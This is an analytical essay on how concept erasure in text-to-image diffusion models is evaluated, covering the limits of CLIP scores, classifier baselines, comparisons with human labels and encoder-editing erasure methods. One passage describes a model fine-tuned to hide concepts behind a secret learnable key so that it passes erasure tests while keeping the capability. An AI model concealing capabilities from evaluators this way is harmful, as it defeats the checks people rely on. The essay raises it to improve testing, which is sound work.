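The text an image is scored against can change the score more than the choice of scorer. In *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts*, Bui, Doan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion, before any erasure, to generate 1,200 images from long prompts, each written to bring out a particular style. They then scored the images against the full prompt, the artist's name alone, and the content alone (the prompt without the name). The averages, out of 100, were as follows.

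| Style | Full prompt | Name alone | Content alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly McKernan | 31.47 | 27.67 | 29.69 |
| Tyler Edlin | 30.63 | 23.67 | 30.12 |
| Kilian Eng | 29.87 | 25.08 | 30.54 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 34.63 | 31.13 | 31.09 |
| *Ajin: Demi-Human* (a manga series) | 30.70 | 27.65 | 25.38 |
| Van Gogh | 33.66 | 30.36 | 28.62 |

The name alone scored lowest for McKernan, Edlin and Eng. For the other three styles the content alone scored lowest, though for Kinkade the difference was negligible. The full prompt scored highest for every style except Eng's.

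The scores for the names differ by more than seven points, even though nothing had been erased. If a tester counted a style as gone when its average fell below 25, Edlin's would count as gone from the start, while Kinkade's could lose six points and still count as present. Edlin's low score could mean that Stable Diffusion is bad at imitating the style or that CLIP does not connect the style with the name, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

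An artist's style can have very little effect on the score for the full prompt. Adding Edlin's name to the content raised the average by only 0.5, and adding Eng's lowered it by 0.7. A method could therefore remove either style, keep the scene intact and barely change the score. The score should be more sensitive to the removal of Van Gogh's style, since adding his name raised the average by five points.

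Bui and colleagues concluded that CLIP would be more useful as a zero-shot classifier for evaluating erasure, but they reported their results for hidden artists as mean CLIP scores against full prompts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure for erased artists.

Classification would cancel anything that raises an image's score for every text, but a name that generally scores low, such as Tyler Edlin's, would still be at a disadvantage. Comparing one name's scores before and after erasure removes that disadvantage, but general changes in the images can still affect the scores.

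Combining the two comparisons largely removes both effects. The tester measures how far the target t leads an alternative a before erasure, and subtracts its lead afterwards:

D = [cos(v_before, t) − cos(v_before, a)] − [cos(v_after, t) − cos(v_after, a)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that images in Edlin's style score 0.237 for "Tyler Edlin" and 0.240 for "Van Gogh" before erasure, and 0.215 and 0.238 afterwards. A classifier picks Van Gogh both times, so its output doesn't change. D is 0.020, so the images have moved away from Edlin relative to Van Gogh. However, D measures a change, so it can be positive when the style has weakened but not disappeared.

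### What a mean can hide

A mean score can mislead even when CLIP scores every image correctly. In another invented example, CLIP gives 0.26 to every picture of Grumpy Cat, 0.21 to any other cat and 0.12 to an empty room. Two erasure methods each produce 100 images from prompts for Grumpy Cat.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 80 empty rooms, 20 Grumpy Cats | 100 ordinary cats |
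| Mean score for "Grumpy Cat" | 0.148 | 0.210 |
| Images that show Grumpy Cat | 20 | 0 |

Method A's mean is (80 × 0.12 + 20 × 0.26) / 100 = 0.148. This looks much better than Method B's mean, although A fails in one image out of five and B never fails. B's mean is higher because B draws a similar animal, as methods with an anchor concept are designed to do, while A's mean is lowered by pictures that have nothing to do with the request.

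In this example, any threshold between 0.21 and 0.26 would give the correct answer. Real scores overlap, so a threshold would produce some errors, but the distribution of scores would still be more informative than the mean. Method A's scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.056, while Method B's are all identical.

The spread in published CLIP scores is large enough that a low mean could include images with the style intact. In their work on adversarial preservation, Bui and colleagues reported scores of 21.57 ± 5.46 for erased artists and 30.13 ± 3.44 for retained ones. If the second number in each pair is the standard deviation across images, a model that produced four images at 18.8 for every one at 32.5 would have about the same mean and spread as the erased artists, and 32.5 is a normal score for an intact style against its full prompt. A model that had weakened the style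 to varying degrees in every image could also produce those figures. Differences between the artists may also account for some of the spread. A histogram for each artist would help distinguish these cases.

### What a forced choice can hide

With two candidate texts, the softmax reduces to

p(target) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (cos(v, t) − cos(v, a))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two cosines, so raising or lowering both by the same amount doesn't change it. The following example uses "church" as the target, "house" as the anchor, a logit scale of 100 and invented scores for two images.

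| Image | "church" | "house" | Probability of "church" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street with a church and a house | 0.25 | 0.27 | 12% |
| Grey noise | 0.11 | 0.10 | 73% |

The street scene is a false absence, because the church is plainly visible, and the noise is a false presence. The noise has a far lower CLIP similarity to "church" than the street scene does, but CLIP gives it six times the street scene's probability.

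Neither percentage estimates the chance that the image contains a church, and both depend on the logit scale. With a scale of 10, the same cosines would give 45 and 52 percent. Counting which text scores highest for each image avoids the choice of scale, but only one text can score highest. If a model drew a church next to a larger house every time, the count for churches could be zero even though every image contained one.

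Adding a neutral text such as "a photo" helps when the image is noise. If the noise scores 0.18 for "a photo", the probability of "church" drops below 0.1 percent. But the neutral text has its own baseline, and might score 0.28 on the street scene, higher than the text for either building. The tester can't rely on "a photo without a church" either, since CLIP handles negation poorly. It is safer to test each concept separately, with a cut-off calibrated for its name, so that the test can find both concepts, one or neither in an image.

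### How the candidate list changes the result

Adding candidates can make the target look more or less present. Suppose a picture of a church scores 0.25 for "church", 0.26 for "monastery", 0.24 for "house" and 0.12 for "garbage truck". These scores are also invented, and the logit scale is again 100.

| Candidate list | Probability of "church" | First choice | Rate from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
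| church, garbage truck | over 99.9% | church | 50% |
| church, house | 73% | church | 50% |
| church, house, monastery | 24% | monastery | 33% |

Every row uses the same picture. The target label easily scores highest against a list of unrelated objects, so such a list is the harder test for an erasure method to pass. If the list is full of near-synonyms, the target scores highest less often, and a visible object can be counted as erased.

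The meaning of a low score also depends on how many texts CLIP chooses from. If CLIP chooses between the target and the anchor, random guessing would pick the target in 50 percent of images, so a rate of 10 percent suggests that the anchor has largely replaced the target. With 200 candidate texts, guessing would pick the target in only 0.5 percent of images. A rate of 10 percent is 20 times that, so the concept probably survives in some of the images.

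The rate expected from random guessing is only a reference point, because CLIP's errors are not random. If every noise image scores 0.11 for "church" and 0.10 for "house", a model that produces only noise gets a target rate of 100 percent for "church". If the two scores are reversed, its target rate is zero. The tester can find the actual baseline by scoring images that show neither concept against the same list of labels.

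The result also depends on how many of the classifier's predictions count. In the work on adversarial preservation, ResNet-50's top prediction missed the object in 22 percent of the unaltered model's images. When Bui and colleagues accepted any of the top five predictions, the miss rate fell to 2.4 percent. In most of the apparent failures, then, the right object was among the next four predictions, which suggests that it was usually in the picture. Accepting five predictions also made ESD's erasure look worse, since the object was still detectable in 11.1 percent of images instead of 4.5 percent. The same choice arises when CLIP compares an image with a long list of names.

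Baselines also vary between concepts. Bui, Vu and colleagues used an image classifier to check Stable Diffusion's images of 25 kinds of object. For most kinds, the correct object was among the classifier's top five guesses nearly every time. For "oboe" and "bell cote", a small structure that holds church bells, the rate was only about 60 percent.

### Three claims about absence

Researchers who report that a concept is gone may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that an image lacks the concept, that the model does not generate it for the prompts they tried, or that the model cannot generate it.

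A low CLIP score can most directly support the claim that a particular image lacks the concept, provided that CLIP has reliably recognised the concept in comparable images, including ones where it is small, partly hidden or drawn in an unusual way. Without such a check, the score may be low because CLIP is poor at recognising the concept.

Whether the model draws the concept for certain prompts is a question about a rate, so it requires many images. Even a perfect scorer leaves some uncertainty. If none of n independent images shows the target, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

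1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the target appears in none of 200 test images, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on how often the generator produces it is 1.5 percent. With only five images, the limit is 45 percent. Even after the 200-image test, a service that produced a million images from similar prompts could therefore show the target in as many as 15,000 of them. The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test.

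An imperfect scorer adds a bias, which the tester can correct if its error rates are known. Let h be the share of target images that the scorer flags, f the share of other images that it flags, and q the share it flags among the altered model's images. The true share of images with the target is then

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

In the earlier example with two kinds of cat, h was 0.84 and f was 0.16. If 30 percent of the altered model's images score above the cut-off, about 21 percent actually show Grumpy Cat. If 16 percent do, false alarms alone would produce that result. The correction assumes that the scorer's error rates stay the same after erasure, but they may change because an altered model can produce faint or distorted versions of the target that are harder to recognise.

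No set of low scores can establish that a model cannot draw a concept. Bui, Doan and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that they built to hide concepts and give them back. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion together with an extra set of vectors, the key, which enters through the cross-attention layers. The training loss was

‖ε_new(target) − ε_old(neutral)‖² + λ ‖ε_new(target, key) − ε_old(target)‖²

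The first term is the usual erasure loss, with a neutral prompt as the anchor. The second trains the altered model, when it also receives the key, to predict the same noise as the original. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

With ordinary prompts, ResNet-50's top guess was something other than the hidden object in 99.2 percent of images. With the key, the classifier found the object in 71.5 percent, close to the unaltered model's 78.0 percent. For ESD, which has no key and aims at real removal, the top guess was something other than the object in 95.5 percent of images from ordinary prompts. Based on ordinary prompts alone, the model that could still draw the objects looked more thoroughly erased than ESD. A perfect CLIP scorer would have had the same problem, because the objects were missing from nearly all the images made with ordinary prompts.

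A company that controls which inputs its users can send can reasonably treat a concept as gone for practical purposes if nobody can make the model draw it without a secret key. This is a claim about a range of inputs, so the evidence has to cover that range. The standard is less reassuring when people can download the model and search for inputs of their own. A single image with a high CLIP score is enough to disprove the claim that a model cannot draw something, once a person has confirmed that the image shows the concept.

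## CLIP verdicts checked against human labels

To correct a CLIP result for its errors, a tester needs to know how often CLIP misses a concept that people can see and how often it reports one that they can't. Measuring these rates requires people to label the images, and few erasure studies have compared such labels with CLIP's verdicts. The existing comparisons are small, and some tested other automatic judges instead of CLIP. They suggest that a scorer's accuracy on ordinary generated images poorly predicts its accuracy on images generated after erasure.

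### Four models without an Eiffel Tower

In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), published a year before their EraseEval paper, Fuchi and Takagi compared CLIP scores with what they saw in the images. They erased the Eiffel Tower from Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately with ESD, SPM, UCE and their own method, which edits the text encoder. They wrote prompts from standard caption templates, generated ten images per prompt and averaged the CLIP scores. They did the same for two landmarks that the models should have kept, Tokyo Tower and the Arc de Triomphe (prompted as "Triumphal arch").

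| Model | Score for "Eiffel Tower" | Score for "Tokyo Tower" | Score for "Triumphal arch" | Sample images for "Eiffel Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.286 | The Eiffel Tower |
| ESD | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.274 | Unrelated to the prompt |
| SPM | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.283 | Unrelated to the prompt |
| UCE | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.284 | A Paris cityscape |
| Their own method | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.281 | A different tower |

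Fuchi and Takagi saw no Eiffel Tower in the sample images from any of the altered models. If the only goal is to remove the tower, the four results are equally good, yet the highest CLIP score is almost twice the lowest. ESD scored lowest because its pictures had nothing to do with the prompt, and judging models by their mean score favors such pictures. Its score of 0.111 is below the 0.15 estimated for a random pairing of COCO photographs and captions, though the two figures may come from different versions of CLIP. UCE used "Paris" as its anchor and drew the city without the tower. These pictures still scored 0.213, probably because captions often mention Paris and the Eiffel Tower together.

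ESD had the lowest score for the target and also did the most damage to a similar landmark, Tokyo Tower, for which its score fell by 0.106.

Fuchi and Takagi concluded that the CLIP score is unsuitable for evaluating erasure. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that differences between low scores do not show which method removed the target better. It contains no example of a false absence. The tower was gone from all the sample images and all four scores had fallen, so a tester who checked only whether the score had dropped would have been right each time. A tester with a fixed cut-off of 0.20 would have passed ESD and SPM but failed the other two, even though their sample images showed no tower either.

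The inspection was also informal, with the two researchers judging a few sample images by eye and using no independent labellers. One of the four methods was their own. They made the sample images with a different sampler from the one used for the scored images, and with twice as many denoising steps, so some scored images could have contained a tower even though the samples did not.

The results for Monet's style are harder to use. UCE, with "impressionism" as its anchor, produced pictures close to the original model's, and Fuchi and Takagi doubted that it had erased the style. Its CLIP score barely changed, from 0.276 to 0.273, which is consistent with their doubt. ESD's sample images looked like photographs instead of paintings, which should have changed its score considerably, but the preprint lists the same scores for ESD as for the original model on Monet, Van Gogh and Picasso. This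 looks like a copying error, so ESD's Monet figures are best left out of comparisons.

### Hand-labelled objects in EMMA

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, compared CLIP with labels more systematically. They needed an object classifier for their benchmark, which covers 206 concepts, and tested three candidates:

- CLIP, which counted an object as present when its cosine similarity passed 0.265.
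- ML-Decoder, a classifier trained on COCO's object categories that can assign several labels to one image.
- ShareGPT4V, a model that writes long captions.

The researchers used MACE, UCE and ESD to erase four objects: bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant. For each object and method, they drew a random sample of 50 images and labelled the objects in them by hand, for a total of 600 images from altered models. They also generated 50 images per object with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

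Their measure of agreement was the Jaccard index. If P is the set of objects that a classifier reports in an image and G is the set that people labelled, the index is

J = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

The index is the number of labels that the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct labels in the two sets combined. It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no labels. The table gives the averages over the four objects.

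| Images from | CLIP | ML-Decoder | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.965 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| After MACE | 0.488 | 0.681 | 0.354 |
| After UCE | 0.515 | 0.653 | 0.355 |
| After ESD | 0.519 | 0.698 | 0.395 |
| Average of the three methods | 0.507 | 0.678 | 0.368 |

CLIP's agreement with people fell by almost half from an index of 0.965 on the original model's images. A researcher who had checked CLIP only on those images would reasonably have trusted it. ShareGPT4V shows this risk even more clearly, since it matched the human labels perfectly on the original model's images but did worst on all the others. Wei and colleagues chose ML-Decoder for their benchmark because it had the highest average on the altered models.

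The index compares whole sets of labels, and the erased object is only one of the labels that may be right or wrong. An index of one half therefore does not show that CLIP misjudges the erased object in half of the images. In each of the following invented cases, the erased object is "cat" and the index is one half.

| Objects in the image | Objects CLIP reports | Index | CLIP's answer for "cat" |
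|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, couch | Couch | 1/2 | False absence |
| Cat, couch | Cat | 1/2 | Correct |
| Couch | Cat, couch | 1/2 | False presence |
| Couch | Couch, chair | 1/2 | Correct |

An average near 0.5 is therefore possible whether CLIP is nearly always right or nearly always wrong about the cat. The index is also unreliable for images without any COCO object. In EMMA, MACE steered erased objects towards "sky", and for a picture of empty sky, a single wrong label makes the index zero. If the classifier correctly reports no objects, the index is zero divided by zero, and the researcher has to choose a value. Wei and colleagues had the labels they needed to calculate how often CLIP missed the erased object and how often it reported it when it was absent, but they gave only the index.

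Wei and colleagues also prompted the original model with just the objects' names, but used both names and indirect descriptions for the altered models, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for "dog". Some of the fall in agreement may come from these descriptions rather than from erasure.

The benchmark's main results show how much describing an object instead of naming it can affect detection. ML-Decoder failed to find the object in 5.7 percent of the unaltered model's images when the prompt named it, 29.3 percent when the prompt used a short description, and 23.2 percent when it used a long one. Four native English speakers matched every description they saw to the right object from five options, so unclear writing does not explain the difference. Either the model often failed to draw what the text described, or it drew the object in a way that was harder for ML-Decoder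 to recognise. To isolate the effect of erasure, Wei and colleagues would have needed to label images that the original model generated from the same descriptions.

The comparison between the three classifiers does not have this problem, because all of them judged the same images. ML-Decoder's lead of 0.17 over CLIP on altered models is good evidence that CLIP with a fixed cut-off is the weaker tool for everyday objects. Part of the reason may be that the cut-off is the same for every name, while baseline scores vary widely between names. In Fuchi and Takagi's test, the unaltered model's pictures of the Eiffel Tower had an average CLIP score of 0.256. With the same version of CLIP and EMMA's cut-off of 0.265, a typical picture from that set would have counted as having no tower. But ML-Decoder's advantage is limited to COCO's categories, which don't include the Eiffel Tower, Grumpy Cat or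 Monet.

### Human ratings of the concepts that should remain

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, collected far more human judgements, but about a different question. Their benchmark, EraseBench, measures how erasing a concept affects related ones, such as tigers after the removal of "cat". They recruited 11 people from their institution and showed each 50 pairs of images, with one image from the original model and one from a model altered with UCE. For each pair, participants chose the image with better overall quality, the one with less noticeable distortion and the one that better fitted the text label. They could also answer "neutral". Nine other people did a similar test for AdvUnlearn, a method that trains a model against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

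People preferred the original model's images on all three questions for both methods. For UCE, the answers about the text label were closer to neutral, so raters often saw little difference in how well the images fitted the label. CLIP's results were similar. Amara and colleagues used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier on images of objects that look like the target. It recognised 85.0 percent of the original model's images, 82.7 percent of UCE's and 64.3 percent of AdvUnlearn's.

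This agreement supports using CLIP to detect damage to other concepts. It doesn't establish whether CLIP is right about the target concept, because the raters saw only concepts that nobody had tried to erase. Their task was also easier, because noticing that a distorted tiger looks worse than an ordinary one is simpler than deciding whether anything catlike is left of an erased cat.

Human labels for the targets would have helped most where CLIP's results were odd. The supplement to *Erasing More Than Intended?* gives CLIP's accuracy for individual concepts, and the figures for three of them are hard to interpret.

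| Target | Original | ESD | UCE | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 14% | 47% | 7% | 19% |
| Goat | 37% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Seal | 53% | 68% | 74% | 67% | 6% |

The results for cats look like successful or partly successful erasure. For goats, CLIP failed to recognise 63 percent of the images before any erasure, although it recognised 98 percent of the images of Nubian goats and 94 percent of those of Boer goats. This may be because CLIP had these breeds among its candidate labels and assigned ordinary goats to them. If so, the figures for "goat" after erasure also understate how many goats remained.

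Taken literally, the last row means that three methods designed to remove seals made the model draw more of them. Perhaps the methods failed and also made the animals less specific, so that CLIP scored "seal" above a label such as "harbor seal". Or the images may have become distorted in a way that raises CLIP's score for "seal". A person could test these explanations by comparing a hundred images from before the erasure with a hundred from after.

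### Other models as judges

Because of doubts about classifiers, several research groups use a larger model as the judge. George and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, whether each image contained the concept, and gave three reasons for not relying on classifiers with fixed labels. First, an ImageNet classifier has no label for Brad Pitt, Pikachu or Van Gogh's style. Second, the style classifier supplied with UnlearnCanvas, a popular erasure benchmark, was trained on images whose "Van Gogh" style differs from the historical paintings in palette, brushwork and composition. Third, classifiers trained on photographs perform worse on generated images, which have unnaturally smooth backgrounds and odd lighting.

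CLIP avoids the first problem, but the second and third could still affect it. How CLIP represents an artist's style depends on the captioned images it was trained on, which were mostly photographs and scans rather than the output of damaged image generators. Qwen2.5-VL is also subject to the third problem.

George and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen2.5-VL, with their own inspection of generated images and others unlike the classifiers' training data. Its answers mostly matched theirs, while conventional classifiers were often wrong. They gave no figures, and the generated images came from the original Stable Diffusion. ShareGPT4V's fall from 1.000 to 0.368 in EMMA shows that such a check may reveal little about altered models. The comparison is imperfect because ShareGPT4V, as a captioner, can leave an object out, while Qwen2.5-VL had to answer a direct question about it.

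The paper uses the CLIP score for another purpose, to measure whether a model still draws the harmless part of the request, so a high score is good. In the tests on erasing "apple", images from the Scissorhands method scored 25.0, and Qwen2.5-VL detected no apple in 76 percent of them. Images from the DUO method scored higher, at 29.4, but Qwen2.5-VL detected no apple in 98 percent. A reader who took the lower CLIP score as a sign of better erasure would have picked Scissorhands, which left apples in more images.

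*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses the standard nudity detector, NudeNet, but warns that this lightweight classifier may be biased and raise false alarms. It also reports verdicts from a multimodal language model. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) gives examples of images that get similar classifier predictions even though people see different amounts of the concept in them. The examples don't measure how common this problem is. The paper proposes examining the generator's internal representations as well as its images.

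A comparison with human labels shows that large models can also fail on altered images. In one experiment, *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal workings of image generators, alters a generator's internal features so that a baseball bat keeps its shape but loses its identity. Three annotators and a recent Qwen vision-language model labelled the results, using the same instructions and the unaltered image for comparison. In 114 images the annotators saw only a stick-like object, not a bat. The Qwen model labelled 53 of these as clearly showing a bat. The intervention had the intended effect in 87.5 percent of cases by the annotators' labels and 37.5 percent by the model's.

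In four of the five experiments with three annotators, the Qwen model agreed with an individual annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. In the experiment where an object had become ambiguous, a common result of partial erasure, the model wrongly reported the object as present. Such mistakes would make an erasure method look worse than it is. Nobody scored these images with CLIP, which may err in the same direction or the opposite one.

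A judge's reliability can also depend on which generator made the images. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), a benchmark of prompts about counterfactual situations, compares automatic ratings with those of two people. It measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.835 on 500 images from Nano Banana Pro but only 0.584 on 500 from FLUX.2-dev, while Qwen3-VL scored 0.736 and 0.754, respectively. Nano Banana Pro is built on Gemini 3 Pro, which may help explain the difference. If agreement can vary that much between two unaltered generators, a tester can't assume it will stay the same after a generator has been altered to stop it drawing a particular object.

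### Labelling a sample from the erased model

The remedy is to measure the scorer's errors on the images it has to judge. The tester draws a random sample from the erased model's output, has people label it, and compares their labels with the scorer's results. The comparison gives the scorer's sensitivity, which is the share of images with the target that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of images without the target that it leaves unflagged. For CLIP, "flagged" may mean that an image scored above a cut-off or that the target's name ranked first in a list.

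The correction is the same as for the two kinds of cat, but the error rates now come from people's labels instead of an assumed distribution of scores. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, it is

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where the apparent rate is the share of images that the scorer flags. Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose CLIP flags 10 percent of an erased model's images and has a specificity of 0.98.

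| Sensitivity | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 8.4% |
| 0.80 | 10.3% |
| 0.60 | 13.8% |
| 0.40 | 21.1% |

At a sensitivity of 0.97, the scorer misses few targets and false alarms make the apparent rate slightly too high, but at 0.60 it misses so many that the apparent rate is too low. If a tester measured 0.97 on the original model's clear pictures but the sensitivity on the erased model's images was 0.60, the tester would correct an apparent rate of 10 percent to 8.4 percent instead of 13.8 percent, making the estimate worse.

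EMMA's figures don't fit this formula because an average Jaccard index is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity. Labelers have to answer the same single question about the target for every image.

A random sample from a well-erased model contains few images of the target, so it gives an imprecise estimate of CLIP's sensitivity. If 8 percent of the model's images show the concept, a sample of 200 contains about 16 of them. If CLIP flags 10 of those 16, its estimated sensitivity is 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.85. With an apparent rate of 10 percent and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate could be from 10 to 24 percent, even before the tester allows for uncertainty in the apparent rate and the specificity.

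When there are thousands of images, it is more efficient to let the scorer sort them first and then label a random sample of each group. Let q be the share of all images that the scorer flags. If people find the target in a share a of the flagged sample and a share b of the unflagged sample, then

true rate = q · a + (1 − q) · b

For example, CLIP flags 1,000 of 10,000 images, and people label 200 from each group. They find the target in 162 of the flagged images and 8 of the unflagged ones, so a is 0.81 and b is 0.04. The estimated true rate is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 11.7 percent. For this model and concept, an estimated 4 percent of low-scoring images still show the target, or about 360 of the 9,000. The confidence interval for b runs from about 1.7 to 7.7 percent. That uncertainty alone puts the true rate between 9.7 and 15.1 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged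 group, so further labelling should focus there.

Human labels can also be unreliable. When Fuchi and Takagi cut the training photographs from four to two, they were unsure whether some of the generated images showed the Eiffel Tower. If labellers may answer "unclear", the tester can calculate the rate twice, first counting those images as showing the target and then as not showing it. A wide gap between the two rates means that the result depends more on how the concept is defined than on the scorer. The annotators in *DifFRACT*'s bat experiment agreed with each other 79 percent of the time, so one person's labels would have been an unreliable standard.

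Labellers should not know the CLIP score or the erasure method, and it helps to mix in images from the original model so that they don't expect the concept to be gone from every image. They will need reference pictures for a living illustrator's style or a minor celebrity. The tester should choose CLIP's cut-off before looking at the labels, or choose it using separate images, because a cut-off adjusted to fit 200 labels will look more accurate on those 200 images than on the rest.

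### When the scorer finds nothing

Erasure papers sometimes report that the scorer did not find the target in any image. With a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.98, the formula then gives a true rate of −2.1 percent. Rounding this up to zero would hide a sign that these error rates may not apply to the images being scored. At a specificity of 0.98, 200 images without the target should produce about four false positives, and the chance of getting none is less than 2 percent. The scorer probably flags these images less readily than the ones the tester used to estimate its specificity, so it may also be missing more targets.

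A generator may still draw a concept even when a scorer that never raises false alarms finds no examples of it. If a perfect scorer finds none in 200 images, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is 1.5 percent. For an imperfect scorer, dividing by its sensitivity, the share of images containing the concept that it detects, raises the limit to 2.5 percent at a sensitivity of 0.60 and 7.4 percent at 0.20. If the scorer can't recognise the faint or distorted versions that the generator draws, its sensitivity to them is zero, and testing more images can't put an upper limit on how often they appear.

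If people check 300 random images and find the concept in none, the true rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, regardless of CLIP's scores. But without any images that contain the concept, they can't estimate how often CLIP detects it when it is present, so another 10,000 low-scoring images can't lower that limit much.

The missing examples could come from a model with the concept only partly erased. Fuchi and Takagi published images from after each round of training. Most traces of the Eiffel Tower had gone by the end of the second round, while bananas lasted until the fifth. People could label images from these intermediate stages and check which ones CLIP flags. The estimate would still come from a different version of the model, but it would cover the half-formed towers and bananas that the original model rarely generates.

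## Erasure methods that edit CLIP's own text encoder

Fuchi and Takagi erased the Eiffel Tower from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by retraining its text encoder, which is the text half of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, and left the U-Net unchanged. Several other methods edit the same encoder. A tester who scores the resulting images with CLIP has to check whether the method changed the images, the CLIP model used for scoring, or both.

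### How an edited encoder scores an unchanged photograph

Suppose a photograph of an apple has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the word "apple", a normal value for a match. The angle between the two vectors is 72.5 degrees. An erasure method now turns the text vector 10 degrees further away, in the plane that contains both vectors. The new score is

cos(72.5° + 10°) = 0.13

The photograph is unchanged, but its score has fallen from that of a good match to slightly below 0.15, the earlier estimate for COCO photographs paired with the wrong captions.

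The direction of the turn matters more than its size. A 10-degree turn at right angles to that plane would lower the score only to 0.295. Because ViT-L/14's vectors have 768 dimensions, a turn of that size in a random direction nearly always leaves the score between 0.28 and 0.31. But erasure training doesn't turn the vector in a random direction. If its loss rewards a weaker match between the word "apple" and pictures of apples, it pushes the text vector in the direction that lowers the score most.

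In *CLIPErase*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) edited both of CLIP's encoders to break the link between a category's name and its pictures. CLIP's accuracy on the forgotten category fell from 86.08 percent to zero on the same photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled images. This test suited their goal of making CLIP itself forget. But the edited CLIP would be useless for testing an image generator, because a CLIP edited to forget apples would miss them even in pictures full of apples.

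Scoring with the edited encoder can also make a successful method look like a failure. Suppose an edit gives "Grumpy Cat" the text vector for "cat". A picture of an ordinary cat that scored 0.25 for "Grumpy Cat" and 0.27 for "cat" before the edit now scores 0.27 for both. The score for "Grumpy Cat" has gone up even though the generator no longer draws Grumpy Cat, and a test that picks the higher-scoring of the two names gives a tie for every image.

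### Four degrees of dependence

The scorer may have more or less in common with the network that the method edited.

| Scorer | Effect of the edit on the scorer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The edited CLIP | The target's text vector moves, and sometimes the image vectors too | The score can change when the images don't |
| An untouched copy of the original CLIP | None | The generator and the scorer represent the concept in the same way |
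| A different CLIP model | None | Similar training can produce similar blind spots |
| A model of another kind, such as an object detector | None | It has errors of its own and often a short list of categories |

Scoring is inherently circular only when it uses the edited CLIP. Any other scorer gives an unchanged picture the same score before and after the edit, so a drop must come from a change in the pictures.

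Testers can avoid the circular case by loading the scorer from OpenAI's original files instead of reusing the generator's encoder. They should still record which files they loaded, because the name "CLIP ViT-L/14" can refer to either the edited model or the original.

### How the methods change the encoder

DiffQuickFix makes one of the smallest edits. Its developers used causal tracing, which finds the internal states a model needs for a given output, and traced visual attributes such as style to the first self-attention block of CLIP's text encoder. DiffQuickFix changes only the matrix that produces this block's attention output, so that the encoder processes "Van Gogh" more like "painting". It computes the new matrix directly from a formula, much as Unified Concept Editing does for matrices in the U-Net.

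This works less well for nudity, according to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. On a subset of I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, DiffQuickFix cut the share of images with detected nudity from 24.81 to 7.09 percent. The CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273, so the edit had damaged image generation for unrelated prompts.

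The same paper introduces HiRM, which changes the weights in one place and measures the result in another. Training updates only the first block of the text encoder, but the loss looks at the output of the last block:

(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c · rₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the last block's vector for token t, rₜ is a direction chosen to replace it, and c sets the replacement's length. HiRM-R uses random directions, while HiRM-S takes them from a related concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". With the loss on the last block, HiRM-R left nudity in 2.47 percent of images and kept the COCO score at 0.301. Applying the loss to the first block's output instead reduced nudity to 0.75 percent of images, but the COCO score fell to 0.187.

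Fuchi and Takagi start from four photographs of the target. They add noise to the photographs, have the U-Net predict the noise, and adjust the text encoder so that the prediction gets worse when the prompt names the target. The U-Net's weights stay fixed. A few rounds of this are enough, and erasing Van Gogh's style takes seven or eight seconds.

CLIPErase works on CLIP's image-text matching directly. Its training loss has three parts:

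L = L_retain + 3 · L_forget + 3 · L_consistency

Training lowers L_forget, the average dot product between the embeddings of pictures of the target and those of their captions. L_retain is CLIP's original contrastive loss on the other image-caption pairs. L_consistency penalises changes in how the model represents those pairs. To test image generation, Yang and colleagues put only the edited text encoder into Stable Diffusion, because the generator does not use CLIP's image encoder.

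AdvUnlearn, which Amara and colleagues also tested, trains the text encoder to resist attacks. It alternates between searching for an input vector that makes the partly erased model draw the target again and training the encoder to stop that input from working. The search takes a lot of compute because each of its steps runs the U-Net. In Fuchi and Takagi's reimplementation, erasing one concept took more than five hours.

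Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use the same two steps in a method called S-GRACE, which takes four minutes. It saves time partly by leaving the U-Net out of the second step. Let t be the original encoder's vector for the target, a its vector for an input found by the search, and u the edited encoder's vector for that same input. For each such input, the loss includes

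[1 + cos(t, u)] + α · [1 − cos(a, u)]

The part with t pushes the edited vector away from the target. The part with a keeps it near its old position, so that it represents something similar rather than noise. Another term keeps related prompts unchanged.

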